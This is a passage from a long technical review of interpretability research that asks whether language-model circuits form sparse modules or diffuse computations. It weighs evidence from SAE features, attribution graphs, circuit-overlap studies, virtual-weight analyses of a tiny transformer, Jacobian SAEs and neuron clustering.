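Five prompts are too few to estimate how often the method fails. If they were a random sample, two successes out of five would be compatible with a true success rate from about 5% to 85%. The standard is also strict, because an answer can come from several features that each narrow the choice. A feature for the surnames of Michaels and a feature for basketball could together select "Jordan" even if neither would alone. Ameisen and colleagues found this arrangement in their 18-layer model. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path promoted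 sports in general and another promoted basketball.

The replication is better evidence about the SAE features than about the model, because a modular computation described with the wrong features would produce the same confusing graphs as a diffuse computation. Udell's team attribute the graphs to SAEs that describe each layer separately, and expect features that span several layers to work better.

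### Words that start with E

A circuit built from average effects can miss what happens on individual prompts. In one experiment, researchers gave 5,000 prompts to Gemma 2 2B. Each prompt showed a few examples with other words, then asked for the first letter of a word, which was always E. They measured the score for E minus the average score for the other 25 letters, and calculated the attribution of each feature in a layer 5 SAE with about 16,000 features. On average, two features had attributions about ten times larger than any other feature's.

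A sparse circuit for this task would probably consist of these two features. But on about 20% of the prompts, such as one with the word "Env", neither was the most important feature. The researchers checked whether the feature that took their place pointed in a similar direction. It had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with either of the two in only 6% of these cases, while nearly a quarter of all features exceeded that threshold (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). They concluded that the computation is diffuse and follows no clear geometric pattern.

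The threshold of 0.025 is very low. Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so two random directions typically have a similarity of about 1/√2,304, or 0.021, either positive or negative. About 22% of random directions would have a similarity above 0.025 with at least one of two given directions, which is close to the figure for features in general. The features that took over in the failures were therefore less aligned with the main two than chance would predict. However, the 6% could reflect only a handful of features, if each took over on many prompts.

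One alternative explanation is feature absorption, a flaw of SAEs in which a general feature fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific feature already encodes the same information. The sparsity penalty is lower when one feature activates instead of two, so an SAE can learn an "elephant" feature that also encodes "starts with E", while the general "starts with E" feature stays inactive on that word. The model would still use a single direction for words that start with E, and only the SAE would split it into separate features.

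Absorption predicts more overlap than the experiment found. Suppose e is the direction for "starts with E", p is a direction for elephants at right angles to e, and the absorbing feature writes p + 0.3e. Its similarity to e is 0.3/√(1 + 0.3²), or 0.29, more than ten times the threshold. The low overlap is therefore evidence against ordinary absorption, provided the two main features point along the direction the model uses for the letter. The "Env" feature may instead carry only the word's identity, with later layers looking up its first letter. The model would then have two ways to reach the answer.

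The replacements might also be backups that take effect when the main features are missing, but the experiment had no test like the one Gong and colleagues used for attention heads. It also compared features by the directions they write, but which inputs activate a feature depends on the direction it reads.

None of these explanations requires diffuse computation, meaning a group with no sparse boundary. The researchers identified the top feature on each failing prompt but did not report how much of the total effect it supplied. If one feature supplies most of the effect on "Env" and another does on "Elephant", each computation is concentrated and the route changes with the word. If the top feature supplies only 2%, the evidence for diffuse computation is much stronger. The study also covered only one letter and one layer.

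Averaging effects across prompts favours features that recur. A feature that adds 2 to the answer's score on one prompt in 500 has an average effect of 0.004, while a feature that adds 0.1 on every prompt has an average effect of 0.1. A researcher who keeps only features with averages above 0.05 would discard the first feature, even though it determines the answer on some prompts. The resulting circuit may look smaller and more stable than the set of features the model uses.

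### Attribution graphs for single prompts

Attribution graphs avoid this problem by describing one prompt at a time. To decide which nodes to keep when they prune a graph, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute size of every edge and scale the edges so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these shares, the influence of each node on each other node is

A + A² + A³ + …

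where A counts direct connections, A² counts paths of two steps, and so on. If feature 1 supplies half of feature 2's input, and feature 2 supplies 40% of the output's, this path has an influence of 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. If feature 1 also supplies 10% of the output's input directly, its total influence on the output is 0.3.

By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. It removes nine in ten nodes and cuts the number of edges about 500-fold. The results for one acronym prompt show that smaller graphs explain less. Completeness here is roughly the share of the input to the important nodes that comes from nodes still in the graph, rather than from errors or removed nodes.

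| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The computation is concentrated in a few nodes, with 27 accounting for more than half of what matters. But the table shows no obvious point where the circuit ends. Adding 82 nodes to the first 55 raises completeness from 0.70 to 0.83, which should not happen if those 55 formed a closed module that produced the acronym. The gains shrink as more nodes are added, and a single prompt can't establish a general pattern.

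Many pruned graphs remain much larger, with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. A graph of 300 nodes can have at most 44,850 edges, one for each pair, so 20,000 edges would connect nearly half of all pairs. Pruning therefore leaves a dense group, as the modular view predicts, but it does not provide information about the removed edges or show whether the group divides further.

### Adding 36 and 59

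Simple addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku is the clearest case of separate parts within a graph. Given the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the model answers 95. There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, so Ameisen and colleagues could check each feature thoroughly by plotting its activity on all of them.

Some features represent the last digits, 6 and 9. They feed a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that feature promotes sums ending in 5. Other features represent the approximate sizes of the numbers and lead to a feature for sums near 92. The two paths meet in features for sums ending in 95, and the model gives the right answer.

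The intermediate step for "6 and 9" is necessary because of how a feature adds up its inputs. If its total input before the nonlinearity is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, then

input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4)

A feature that detects every sum of 5 must have a positive input for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. If each digit contributes separately to the input, the inputs for these two pairs have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. At least one of those must then be positive too, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model therefore needs features for narrower combinations of digits before it can represent the sum. These features make the circuit larger but no less modular.

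To test the paths, the researchers reversed the activations of one group of features at a time. Reversing the features for the final 6 suppressed the later features on the last-digit path but left the path for approximate size mostly intact. The model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit that 9 + 9 would give. Doubling the other digit doesn't always explain the result, since reversing the features for the final 9 produced 91 instead of the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. Reversing the features for approximate size suppressed the size path and left the last-digit path alone.

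This is stronger evidence than an ordinary ablation, because each path can fail while the other continues. It supports the view that two small groups of features, with few connections between them until they meet, perform different parts of one calculation. But the researchers tested the paths against each other, not against the rest of the model. They also left necessary but uninteresting features out of their diagrams, such as those that recognise a maths problem, and chose not to measure whether the simplified diagrams were sufficient.

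The method of intervention also guarantees part of the result. The researchers held attention patterns fixed and, over a chosen range of layers, set the MLP outputs to values calculated in advance. Within that range, an intervention can't have knock-on effects, and its direct effects on other features are almost certain to match the graph. Changes in later features and in the final answer are more informative. Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. The graph's predictions became much less accurate many layers after an intervention.

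*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) found a similar separation in how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital. Inhibiting the features for "capital" did the reverse. Replacing the Texas features with California features from another prompt made the model answer "Sacramento".

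The successful swap shows that the rest of the circuit can work with a different state, as we would expect of a part with a stable interface. Replacements that weren't US states sometimes had to be stronger to change the answer, so they may fit the circuit less well. The graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas towards Austin alongside the route through Texas, so a boundary around this behaviour has to include both.

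### How often the graphs succeed

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The published examples are therefore a selected sample. They show that some compact paths exist, but we can't use them to estimate how often a language model's circuits are compact.

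The method's failure in the other three quarters of cases doesn't show that the computation is diffuse either, because the method has known limitations. The graphs take attention patterns as given, so when a prompt asks in which year the Second World War ended and offers three options, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the correct option but doesn't show how the model recognised that option as correct. When a prompt requested malware using words with scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on those words were reconstruction errors. Either problem can make the graph of a perfectly modular circuit unreadable.

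Features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each relevant feature was active on only some. Features also became less general as the dictionary grew. If each of twelve attribution graphs contains a different "say during" feature, comparing the graphs will reveal no common circuit, even if the model uses the same mechanism each time.

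### Why researchers still group features by hand

Ameisen and colleagues combine features into supernodes to make the graphs readable. In a prompt about the fictional National Digital Analytics Group, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues treat them as one node because only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, and all three features promote the same later features.

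The researchers tried to automate the grouping of features into supernodes by clustering features with similar write directions or similar connections in the graph. No automatic method produced all the groupings they needed, because the right grouping depends on the prompt. In a question about computers, for example, the three "digital" features might belong with features for electronics, and the first letter of "digital" would be irrelevant. Some of the supernodes also include features that respond to several unrelated things. One feature in the Michael Jordan group responds more strongly to "synergy" than to Michael Jordan.

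This failure is only weak evidence against modules, because most supernodes are role groups, which a search for dense groups would probably not find. However, the need to regroup features for each prompt is evidence against the simple view that every feature has one fixed place in the model. It fits better with overlapping modules, or with overly specific features that the model combines as needed.

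Grouping features by hand also leaves room for bias, since an analyst could adjust the groups until they fit the explanation. Lindsey and colleagues reduced this risk by fixing the groups and their labels before measuring the effects of interventions. The labels can still be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatically generated labels, but generally found human labels more reliable. Even so, when they relied on ordinary text examples, they thought the "6 and 9" feature detected sums ending in 5. They discovered the error only because they could test every possible sum.

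Automation has worked better for choosing behaviours than for grouping features. Marks and colleagues clustered Pythia-70M's next-token predictions across a large collection of text, using measures such as the gradients that each prediction would produce in training. They then traced a circuit for each cluster, which yielded thousands of circuits without a human choosing the tasks. They regard evaluating these clusters and circuits as an open problem.

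In two of the clusters examined, what looked like one behaviour involved more than one mechanism. To continue a numbered list, the model combined general features for "the next item" with narrow features that recognise a repeated pattern, such as "Chapter 3" following "Chapter 2". To predict "to" before a verb, the model used one mechanism that recognised phrases like "excited to" and another that recognised phrases like "asked us to". Both mechanisms affected the output in the last layer without fully merging. A behaviour that seems like a natural unit to a researcher may therefore correspond to several small circuits, which would look like one larger, less tidy circuit if traced as a single task.

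### How much different circuits share

If each circuit were a separate module, circuits for unrelated behaviours should share few features, though circuits for related behaviours might share many. Marks and colleagues found that the circuits for agreement across a relative clause and across a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars have") shared over 85% of their features in both models. Many of the shared features detected the start of either kind of phrase. These seem to be two uses of one circuit for agreement over a distance. The circuit for simple agreement shared fewer features with them, although it used many of the same detectors for singular and plural nouns.

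Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, studied sharing between circuits in a transformer with 58 million parameters that they had trained on ten operations for editing strings of symbols. They found each circuit by learning a mask that kept as few individual activations as possible while preserving the model's output. The six circuits for operations on a single string each scored above 0.94 out of 1 for faithfulness on their own task. Several also worked on related tasks. For example, the circuits for repeating a string and for swapping its first and last symbols could both copy a string well.

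Mondorf and colleagues also combined circuits, for instance by taking all the units in either of two circuits, to perform tasks that neither circuit handled alone. We would expect this if circuits were made of reusable parts, and it fits a picture of modules nested inside larger modules. But the model learned only operations that were designed to be built out of one another, so the result shows that a transformer can learn reusable parts when its task has them, not that a general language model does.

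*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that in GPT-2 Medium, the circuit for choosing the right name and a circuit for identifying an object's colour share about 78% of their attention heads. The tasks have no obvious wording in common, but both require the model to pick one item from several in the prompt. The researchers interpret the overlap as reuse of a general process.

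High overlap between large components may be weaker evidence of a shared process than this suggests. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared six tasks in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. The tasks included addition, Boolean logic, completing sentences with names and answering science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores, then defined the task's circuit as the units selected in at least half of the examples.

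They measured specificity by removing circuits and comparing the results:

specificity gap = (drop in accuracy on a task when its own circuit is removed) − (average drop on that task when another task's circuit is removed)

A large gap means the circuit matters especially for its own task. With attention heads and whole MLPs as units, the average gap was only 0.7 percentage points, so removing a different task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 14 MLPs and three attention heads. One of those heads mostly attended to the start of the text, a general-purpose role unrelated to any of the tasks. Two circuits can therefore have most of their components in common without using the same algorithm.

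Li and Subramani removed only the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not to the circuit it was paired with. For five of the six tasks, this damaged unrelated tasks about as much as the task itself. Addition was a partial exception, since accuracy fell by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

Features were much more specific than whole components. In Gemma-2-2B, the average gap was 28% of the model's original accuracy for circuits of SAE features and 30% for circuits of neurons, while circuits of whole components showed no gap. This is good evidence that the overlap between large components partly reflects different features sharing the same MLP, as the modular view predicts.

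The feature circuits varied greatly between examples of the same task. Li and Subramani calculated what share of each example's circuit belonged to the circuit for the task as a whole. Across the five models, the median was 89% for large components but only about 4% for neurons. In Gemma-2-2B, the share for features was slightly higher than for neurons. The neurons and features that recur in most examples matter to the task, but they make up a small share of the high-scoring ones on any single example.

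One possible reason is that these other units represent the content of the example. A science question about plants activates different features from one about magnets, even if the model chooses between the answers in the same way. Consistent with this, the neuron circuits varied less for Boolean logic and for a multiple-choice task about colours, where the wording changes little. On this account, a task has a small stable core that receives inputs from a changing set of features. The core would be a module only if those inputs reached it through just a few connections. Li and Subramani measured which units matter but not how they connect, so their experiment doesn't show whether this is the case.

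The attribution method also has a large effect on which circuit is found. Li and Subramani used two methods and measured the overlap between circuits as the number of units in both divided by the number in either. For large components, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, lower than the 0.56 between one method's circuits for different tasks. For neurons, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.16, but circuits for different tasks shared almost no neurons, except those for two sets of questions from the same science exam benchmark.

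## Connections between features across the whole model

Circuits for one task and graphs of one prompt leave out what the same features do on other tasks and prompts, so they can look self-contained when they aren't. A true module would have few connections to features outside it in every context. Studying virtual weights is a natural way to look for such modules, because the virtual weight between two features is the same on every prompt.

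Ameisen and colleagues describe a graph of this kind, with understandable units and connections that hold everywhere, as the "North Star" of circuit research. They worked mainly with single prompts because interference made the whole-model graph hard to read. For example, one feature in their 18-layer model promotes the names of games, but many of its largest virtual weights connect it to features with no clear link to games.

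### Reweighting by joint activity

One remedy is to shrink the virtual weights between features that are rarely active together. Let V be the virtual weight from an earlier feature i to a later feature j, let aᵢ and aⱼ be their activations, and let E stand for the average over many tokens. Ameisen and colleagues use two versions:

ERA = V × E[aᵢ, counted only when aⱼ > 0]

TWERA = V × E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

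ERA (expected residual attribution) is the average amount that the earlier feature adds to the later one while the later one is active. TWERA, the target-weighted version, gives more weight to tokens where the later feature is strongly active, because weak activations are often polysemantic.

Suppose the later feature always activates at strength 1. One earlier feature has a virtual weight of 0.1 and is active at strength 2 on all the same tokens, so its TWERA is 0.2. Another has a virtual weight of 1 but is active, also at strength 2, on only one in a thousand of those tokens, so its TWERA is 0.002. When the researchers ranked the game feature's connections by TWERA, many more of them made sense.

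TWERA has two flaws that matter for modularity. Some tiny virtual weights score high because their features are often active together, so the ranking depends heavily on which features co-occur in the text. TWERA also misses inhibition. If one feature always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, and their connection scores zero even though it has an effect. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, features for well-known people and things suppress features that represent being unable to answer.

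Both flaws can make a graph look more modular than it is. In the earlier four-feature model of French and Python, only 63% of the raw virtual weight lies inside the two pairs. Reweighting by ERA raises this share to 100%, because the closing-bracket feature never fires on French text. If every document is Python with French comments, the share falls back to 63%. Some groups in the reweighted graph therefore reflect the text, and reweighting removes any connection through which one group suppresses another.

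The other remedy is to study a narrow subject. To study addition, Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features active on at least 10 of 10,000 problems. Most of the remaining connections were easy to interpret. Features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8", for example, fed features that promote numbers ending in 5. But choosing features by subject also removes every connection between that subject and the rest of the model, so the result can't show whether addition is a module.

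Outside such cases, the researchers found most whole-model connections difficult to understand, partly because features also affect one another through attention, which these virtual weights leave out. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports a similar limit for weight-based descriptions of transcoder features. Only 59% of features in GPT-2, 33% in Gemma-2-2B and 25% in a Llama model received a validated description that didn't depend on the input, and most of the interpretable features were tied to particular tokens.

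### Every connection in a tiny model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson measured how individual virtual weights affect a model's predictions. They trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and a residual stream of 256 dimensions, then replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features. The model has no normalisation, so each path through it is a fixed product of matrices. Multiplying these matrices turns its 2.9 million parameters into the 331 million virtual weights mentioned earlier.

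| From | To | Route | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens and positions | Next-token scores | Direct | 21 million |
| Tokens and positions | Next-token scores | Through attention | 84 million |
| Tokens and positions | Features | Direct | 21 million |
| Tokens and positions | Features | Through attention | 84 million |
| Features | Next-token scores | Direct | 17 million |
| Tokens and positions | Tokens and positions | Deciding where heads attend | 105 million |

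The expanded model reproduces the original's output exactly, provided that the transcoder's error is added back as a separate term.

The researchers scored weights in two ways. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. It estimates the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the predictions with and without the weight. For a weight w that leads to an output token, it is

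effectiveness = ½w² × E[s²p(1 − p)]

where s is the activity of the source and p is the probability the model gives that token. Take a weight of 2 from a source that is active at strength 1 on one token in a thousand. If the output token has a probability of 0.5 on those occasions, the effectiveness is 0.0005. If its probability is one in a million, the effectiveness is 250,000 times smaller. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if it promotes a token that other parts of the model have ruled out.

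Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when the weight is removed. A negative value means that the weight makes predictions worse. For a weight to an output token, the change in loss on each token is

log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))), plus sw if the token really comes next

Suppose a weight adds 1 to a token's score and the model then gives that token a probability of 0.01. Removing the weight raises the loss by 0.99 when the token comes next and lowers it by about 0.006 when it doesn't. The weight therefore helps on average only if the token comes next more than about 0.6% of the time. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so the researchers needed a billion tokens to estimate their average helpfulness reliably.

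### From "IN" to "utions"

The model can finish the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" to the next-token scores promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse. It persists because other paths push "utions" down, leaving the weight about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking the weights by effectiveness moves "E" up to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

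Three paths contribute to the prediction. The direct path scores " Mrs" highest, the attention path "ely" and the MLP path "ATION". The model predicts "E" because it is the only continuation that all three paths score fairly highly. The paths share the computation, but a single module could still contain them all.

Only some large weights are misleading. A feature for Chinese text has its largest weights to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights are helpful. A feature for word endings in European languages, especially French, has some of its largest weights to Arabic script. Ranking by effectiveness moves the weights to Arabic script down, although some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones.

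A feature for line breaks in code shows how strong connections can cancel out. Its largest positive inputs come from the token's position in the text, which seems unrelated to code. Position reaches the feature both directly and through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant total. Negative weights from spaces and other whitespace matter more. They raise the amount of evidence the feature needs from attention before it activates on those tokens. A line break has a weak positive weight, so it doesn't raise the requirement. A graph of raw virtual weights would give this feature many strong connections to position that carry almost no information.

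### How many connections matter

The weights from "IN" to the outputs vary in effectiveness by about ten orders of magnitude. But there is no gap between the effective weights and the ineffective ones, so there is no obvious cutoff for what counts as a connection.

Turner, Wu and Batson removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective. Removing 70% raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. For comparison, the full model's loss is about 4.9 nats lower than that of uniform guessing. Removing 99%, which leaves about as many weights as the original model has parameters, seriously damaged the model.

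Helpfulness was too expensive to compute for every weight, even in so small a model. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% helped on average and 12.7% did nothing. The rest did harm, but the helpful weights' total benefit was about 13 times the harmful weights' total cost. Most of the benefit came from a small share of the weights:

| Standard | Share of weights needed | Approximate number |
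|---|---|---|
| Loss rises by only 0.01 nats | 30% | 99 million |
| Loss rises by only 0.07 nats | 15% | 50 million |
| Keep 99% of the total help | 13.6% | 45 million |
| Keep 90% of the total help | 2.4% | 8 million |

The first two rows come from actually removing weights, and the last two come from adding up the effects of removing each weight alone. The last row is less certain than it looks because 2.4% of the sample is only about 190 weights.

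These results give the modular view some support because help is concentrated. The pruning experiment also tested whether very weak connections add up to something important. Removing about 232 million of them together made a difference of only 0.01 nats. The weakest 70% of this model's connections therefore did not jointly outweigh a circuit, which was the risk in the earlier example of 10,000 weak inputs.

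These results also give some support to the diffuse view. Getting 90% of the help takes eight million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model, and getting 99% takes another 37 million. Connections of middling strength matter, since cutting the graph from 30% of its weights to 15% did several times as much harm as removing the first 70%. If a one-layer model needs tens of millions of connections, a reader is unlikely to understand a large model by listing its connections.

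These densities also limit how the connections can be grouped. If the features divide into k groups of equal size, with every possible connection inside each group and none between groups, the groups contain 1/k of all possible connections. To hold 99% of the help, they must contain at least 13.6% of the possible connections, so there can be at most seven groups. For 90% of the help, there can be at most 41. There could be more groups if their sizes were unequal, but at least one would have to be large. Hundreds of separate modules of equal size could not account for this model's performance in terms of these features, although overlapping modules still could, because a feature might belong to several of them.

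### Whether the features are to blame

Turner, Wu and Batson attribute the dense connections they found to the basis, meaning the set of units whose connections they counted. The same model can have dense connections in one basis and sparse ones in another, so they don't conclude that the model lacks a sparse structure. They suggest, for example, that the model may first sort tokens into categories such as languages or parts of speech.

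Suppose 2,000 tokens tend to end words and another 2,000 tend to begin them. If every token in the first set promotes every token in the second, the token graph contains four million helpful weights. A single intermediate unit for "a new word begins" would replace these with 4,000 weights. The graph would be much sparser, but the new unit would be a hub connected to most of the vocabulary. A better basis could therefore reduce the number of connections without revealing small modules.

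A better basis would probably help more than a better way to rank the weights. On the toy network with known connections, *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) used a learned ranking to filter out interference weights and reached a lower loss than the full network. But nearly half the weights in the tiny language model are helpful, and the model needs them however they are ranked. Turner, Wu and Batson therefore suspect that no other score would do much better than theirs.

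The dictionary is flawed, since several of the transcoder's features are polysemantic and the attention heads probably are too. But interference also appears in the direct path from tokens to outputs, where the units are vocabulary tokens and don't need to be extracted. Flaws in the dictionary therefore don't explain the interference between "IN" and "utions".

The model is also poorly suited to studying circuits because all its features are in one layer. No feature connects to another, and the longest chain runs from a token through one feature to an output. A larger model could have modules that span several layers. The training run was also short, at about 98 million tokens, and the loss was still falling when it ended. More training might have removed some harmful weights or added more helpful ones.

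For larger models, the measurements would need substitutes that take less compute. In the tiny model, effectiveness gave results quite similar to those from a version of ERA that also counted inhibition, by working out whether a feature would have activated without the weight. This similarity is some support for reweighting by joint activity.

### Training dictionaries to have few connections

Another approach is to look for a better basis by training the dictionary to have sparse connections. In one early experiment on Pythia-70M, a researcher gave every virtual weight an on/off switch and penalised the number left on. The switches stayed the same for every prompt, so two features were either always connected or never connected. The dictionaries covered all six layers and included attention SAEs and cross-layer transcoders, but the experiment kept the model's original attention patterns.

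In the version the researcher examined most closely, the typical feature had about 100 incoming connections. A feature for capitalised words after "of" had 169. Many features and connections made sense, but others didn't. Reconstruction got worse as the number of connections fell.

The experiment is weak evidence for either view. Many features never activated. This also happened in ordinary dictionaries trained for comparison, so the training method probably had a more basic fault. Reconstruction stayed poor even with every connection switched on, because each layer passed its errors to the next. The researcher drew no firm conclusion about whether sparse connections were achievable.

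Feature splitting, in which a dictionary divides one general feature into many specific ones, may be a harder problem to fix. A later feature that responds to animals might need separate connections from "elephant", "lizard", "cat" and hundreds of other features, when one connection from an "animal" feature would have been enough. The researcher found cases where splitting hid the direction that mattered to the computation.

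The model may use a general "animal" direction to classify a noun as an animal and a specific "elephant" direction to retrieve the fact that it has a trunk, but a dictionary can't simply include both. If both features are active, their shared part contributes twice to the reconstruction, and the sparsity penalty applies to both. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn general and specific features together, may reduce the problem, but it isn't clear that they remove it.

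Splitting features increases the number of connections but does not necessarily weaken the groups. If every feature splits into three copies, and each copy keeps all the original's connections, then every connection becomes nine, both within and between groups, so modularity (Q) and conductance stay the same. They change when some features split more than others. If "animal" splits into 300 features and no other feature splits, its connections will dominate the graph, including any to other groups.

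### Sparse links through one MLP

Jacobian SAEs give clearer results but cover a smaller part of the model. These are the pairs of SAEs, one before an MLP and one after it, that Farnik and colleagues trained with a penalty on the links between them. Training minimises this loss:

loss = reconstruction error of both SAEs + (λ/k²) × (sum of |Jᵢⱼ|)

Jᵢⱼ is the rate at which output feature i changes as input feature j changes. Each SAE has k = 32 active features per token, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers trained the SAEs on 300 million tokens for each of three Pythia models, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. In the largest model, a λ of about 0.5 gave the best balance between sparse links and accurate predictions. The features were about as easy to interpret as ordinary SAE features. Training took roughly twice as long as training a single ordinary SAE (72 minutes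 versus 33 in one comparison).

A penalty on the size of links could shrink them all without making them sparser. The researchers checked, and found that the weak links shrank much more than the strongest ones. They also tested whether the rate of change, which describes only tiny adjustments, predicts the effect of a large one. When they lowered input features by 1, compared with a typical activation of 2.5, the output features changed by about the predicted amount in 97.7% of cases. Of 10,000 links examined, 88% followed a straight line, and another 10% were flat up to a threshold and straight after it.

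Another experiment, on Pythia-70M, found similarly simple links between ordinary SAE features. In four of the five layers tested, a linear formula predicted at least 96% of the features after the MLP almost as well as a small neural network did. With a penalty on the weights, the formula for some features was short. One feature was approximately 0.26 times a feature for "former", plus 0.23 times one for "old" and 0.10 times one for "young". Such a formula describes a correlation, so it doesn't establish that the model computes the feature that way.

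The penalty made links much sparser in trained models than in models with random weights. With ordinary SAEs, the difference was small. Trained models therefore do have sparse links, but finding them requires a dictionary trained with the penalty.

The penalty also applies to each token separately, so an output feature with three strong inputs on each of 10,000 tokens could have the same three throughout or thousands of different ones. The strength of any one link was fairly stable. In the largest model, it typically varied by about 30% of its average size from token to token, though many of these estimates come from only a handful of tokens. But the active features change from token to token, and the study doesn't report how many distinct strong inputs a feature has over a whole body of text. The method also handles only one MLP at a time, so it can't trace a circuit from layer to layer.

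### Measuring groups as well as sparsity

All of these results count connections but don't measure how they are grouped. A graph with 2.5% of all possible connections, about the share that accounts for 90% of the help in the tiny model, could consist of 40 completely separate groups, with a Q of about 0.98. It could also be random, in which case even the best division would have a Q below 0.2 if each feature had 100 connections.

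A test for grouping would need a model with several layers and a dictionary that covers all of them. It would score each connection by its effect on the output, as Turner, Wu and Batson do, and include the routes through attention. A researcher could search for groups using only the strongest few per cent of connections, but should include the weak ones when calculating conductance. Otherwise, the calculation could miss thousands of small, useful connections that cross the boundary between groups.

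The comparison with chance has to account for features being active together, because connections between such features will score higher whatever the model has learned. One way to do this is to keep the activity fixed and shuffle the virtual weights among pairs of features in the same two layers. If the groups are just as strong after the shuffle, they come from the text, but if they become much weaker, the model's weights must contribute to them.

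The conductance of a group of features depends only on the connections that involve that group, which makes the size of the graph less of an obstacle. Ten million features form about 50 trillion pairs, but only about two billion of those include a feature from a given group of 200. A researcher could estimate the total strength of these connections from a sample, though the sample would have to be large because a few connections account for most of the effect.

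No published study appears to have run this test on features, though several come close. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) applies standard methods for finding groups to SAE features from different layers. One group of 11 features concerns C++, and another of 24 mixes the names "Allen" and "Adams". But the links in its graphs measure how similarly two features activate, not whether one contributes to the other.

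*Transformer Connectomics*, the study that compared wiring and joint activity among attention heads, uses a sounder procedure. The researchers chose the division with the highest modularity before checking how well it matched published circuits, so the known circuits couldn't influence the groups. They also compared the division with random graphs in which each head kept its number of connections. However, they searched for groups in the graph of joint activity, not the wiring, and set negative correlations to zero, so heads with opposing activity count as unconnected.

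*The Communication Map of a Transformer* does use weights, and covers every head and neuron. It measures the coupling between a component that writes to the residual stream and one that reads from it as

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ × ‖W‖)

where W is the matrix that writes, R is the matrix that reads and ‖ ‖ is the overall size of a matrix. If the two have random orientations in a stream of d dimensions, C² averages exactly 1/d, so every pair has a known chance level. Between 70% and 89% of pairs of heads were far from that level. Some were strongly coupled, and others overlapped less than chance would predict, as though training had kept them apart. At the level of heads, then, the wiring is far from random, but it isn't sparse.

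The heads of GPT-2 small fell into five groups, one of which contained all five of the heads known to copy repeated text. Removing that group destroyed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy from its prompt. If heads were assigned at random to five equal groups, the chance of all five copying heads landing together would be 1 in 625. But these heads do the same job and read similar inputs, which may be why they are grouped together. The division as a whole also scored no higher than chance would predict. Richard Zhe Wang, who made the map, points out that features could be added as readers and writers in the same way as heads and neurons, but leaves that to future work.

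## Groups found without choosing a behaviour first

Circuit studies usually begin with a behaviour a researcher has chosen, such as verb agreement or addition. Even the automated search by Marks and colleagues defined the behaviours first, then traced a circuit for each. A stricter test is to group the units without reference to any behaviour, then remove the groups and measure what the model loses. If a model consists of modules, these groups should have recognisable functions far more often than random groups. Researchers have tried this with neurons, attention heads and SAE features, but almost every search used some knowledge of behaviours.

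### Neurons that matter on the same prompts

Shilov and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, ran the largest search. They gave Llama-3.1-8B ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. About half a million further prompts targeted behaviours that seemed likely to depend on few neurons, such as completing code, so the search was not entirely blind. For each prompt, the researchers scored every MLP neuron at the last token:

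score = |activation × gradient of log P(most likely next token)|

They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, or 150 out of about 430,000. To check the scores, they compared them with an earlier study that had located neurons for addition in layer 18. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in that layer included 61% to 93% of those addition neurons, depending on the type of question.

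They then linked neurons that reached the top five on the same prompts more often than expected by chance. A link's strength is the number of standard deviations by which the actual count exceeds the expected count. If two neurons each reach the top five on 1% of ten million prompts, they would appear together about 1,000 times by chance, with a standard deviation of about 30. A link requires at least eight standard deviations, so these two neurons would need to appear together about 1,250 times.

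An algorithm called Leiden then looks for the division of the graph with the highest value of

Σ over groups of [total strength of links inside the group − γ × number of pairs in the group]

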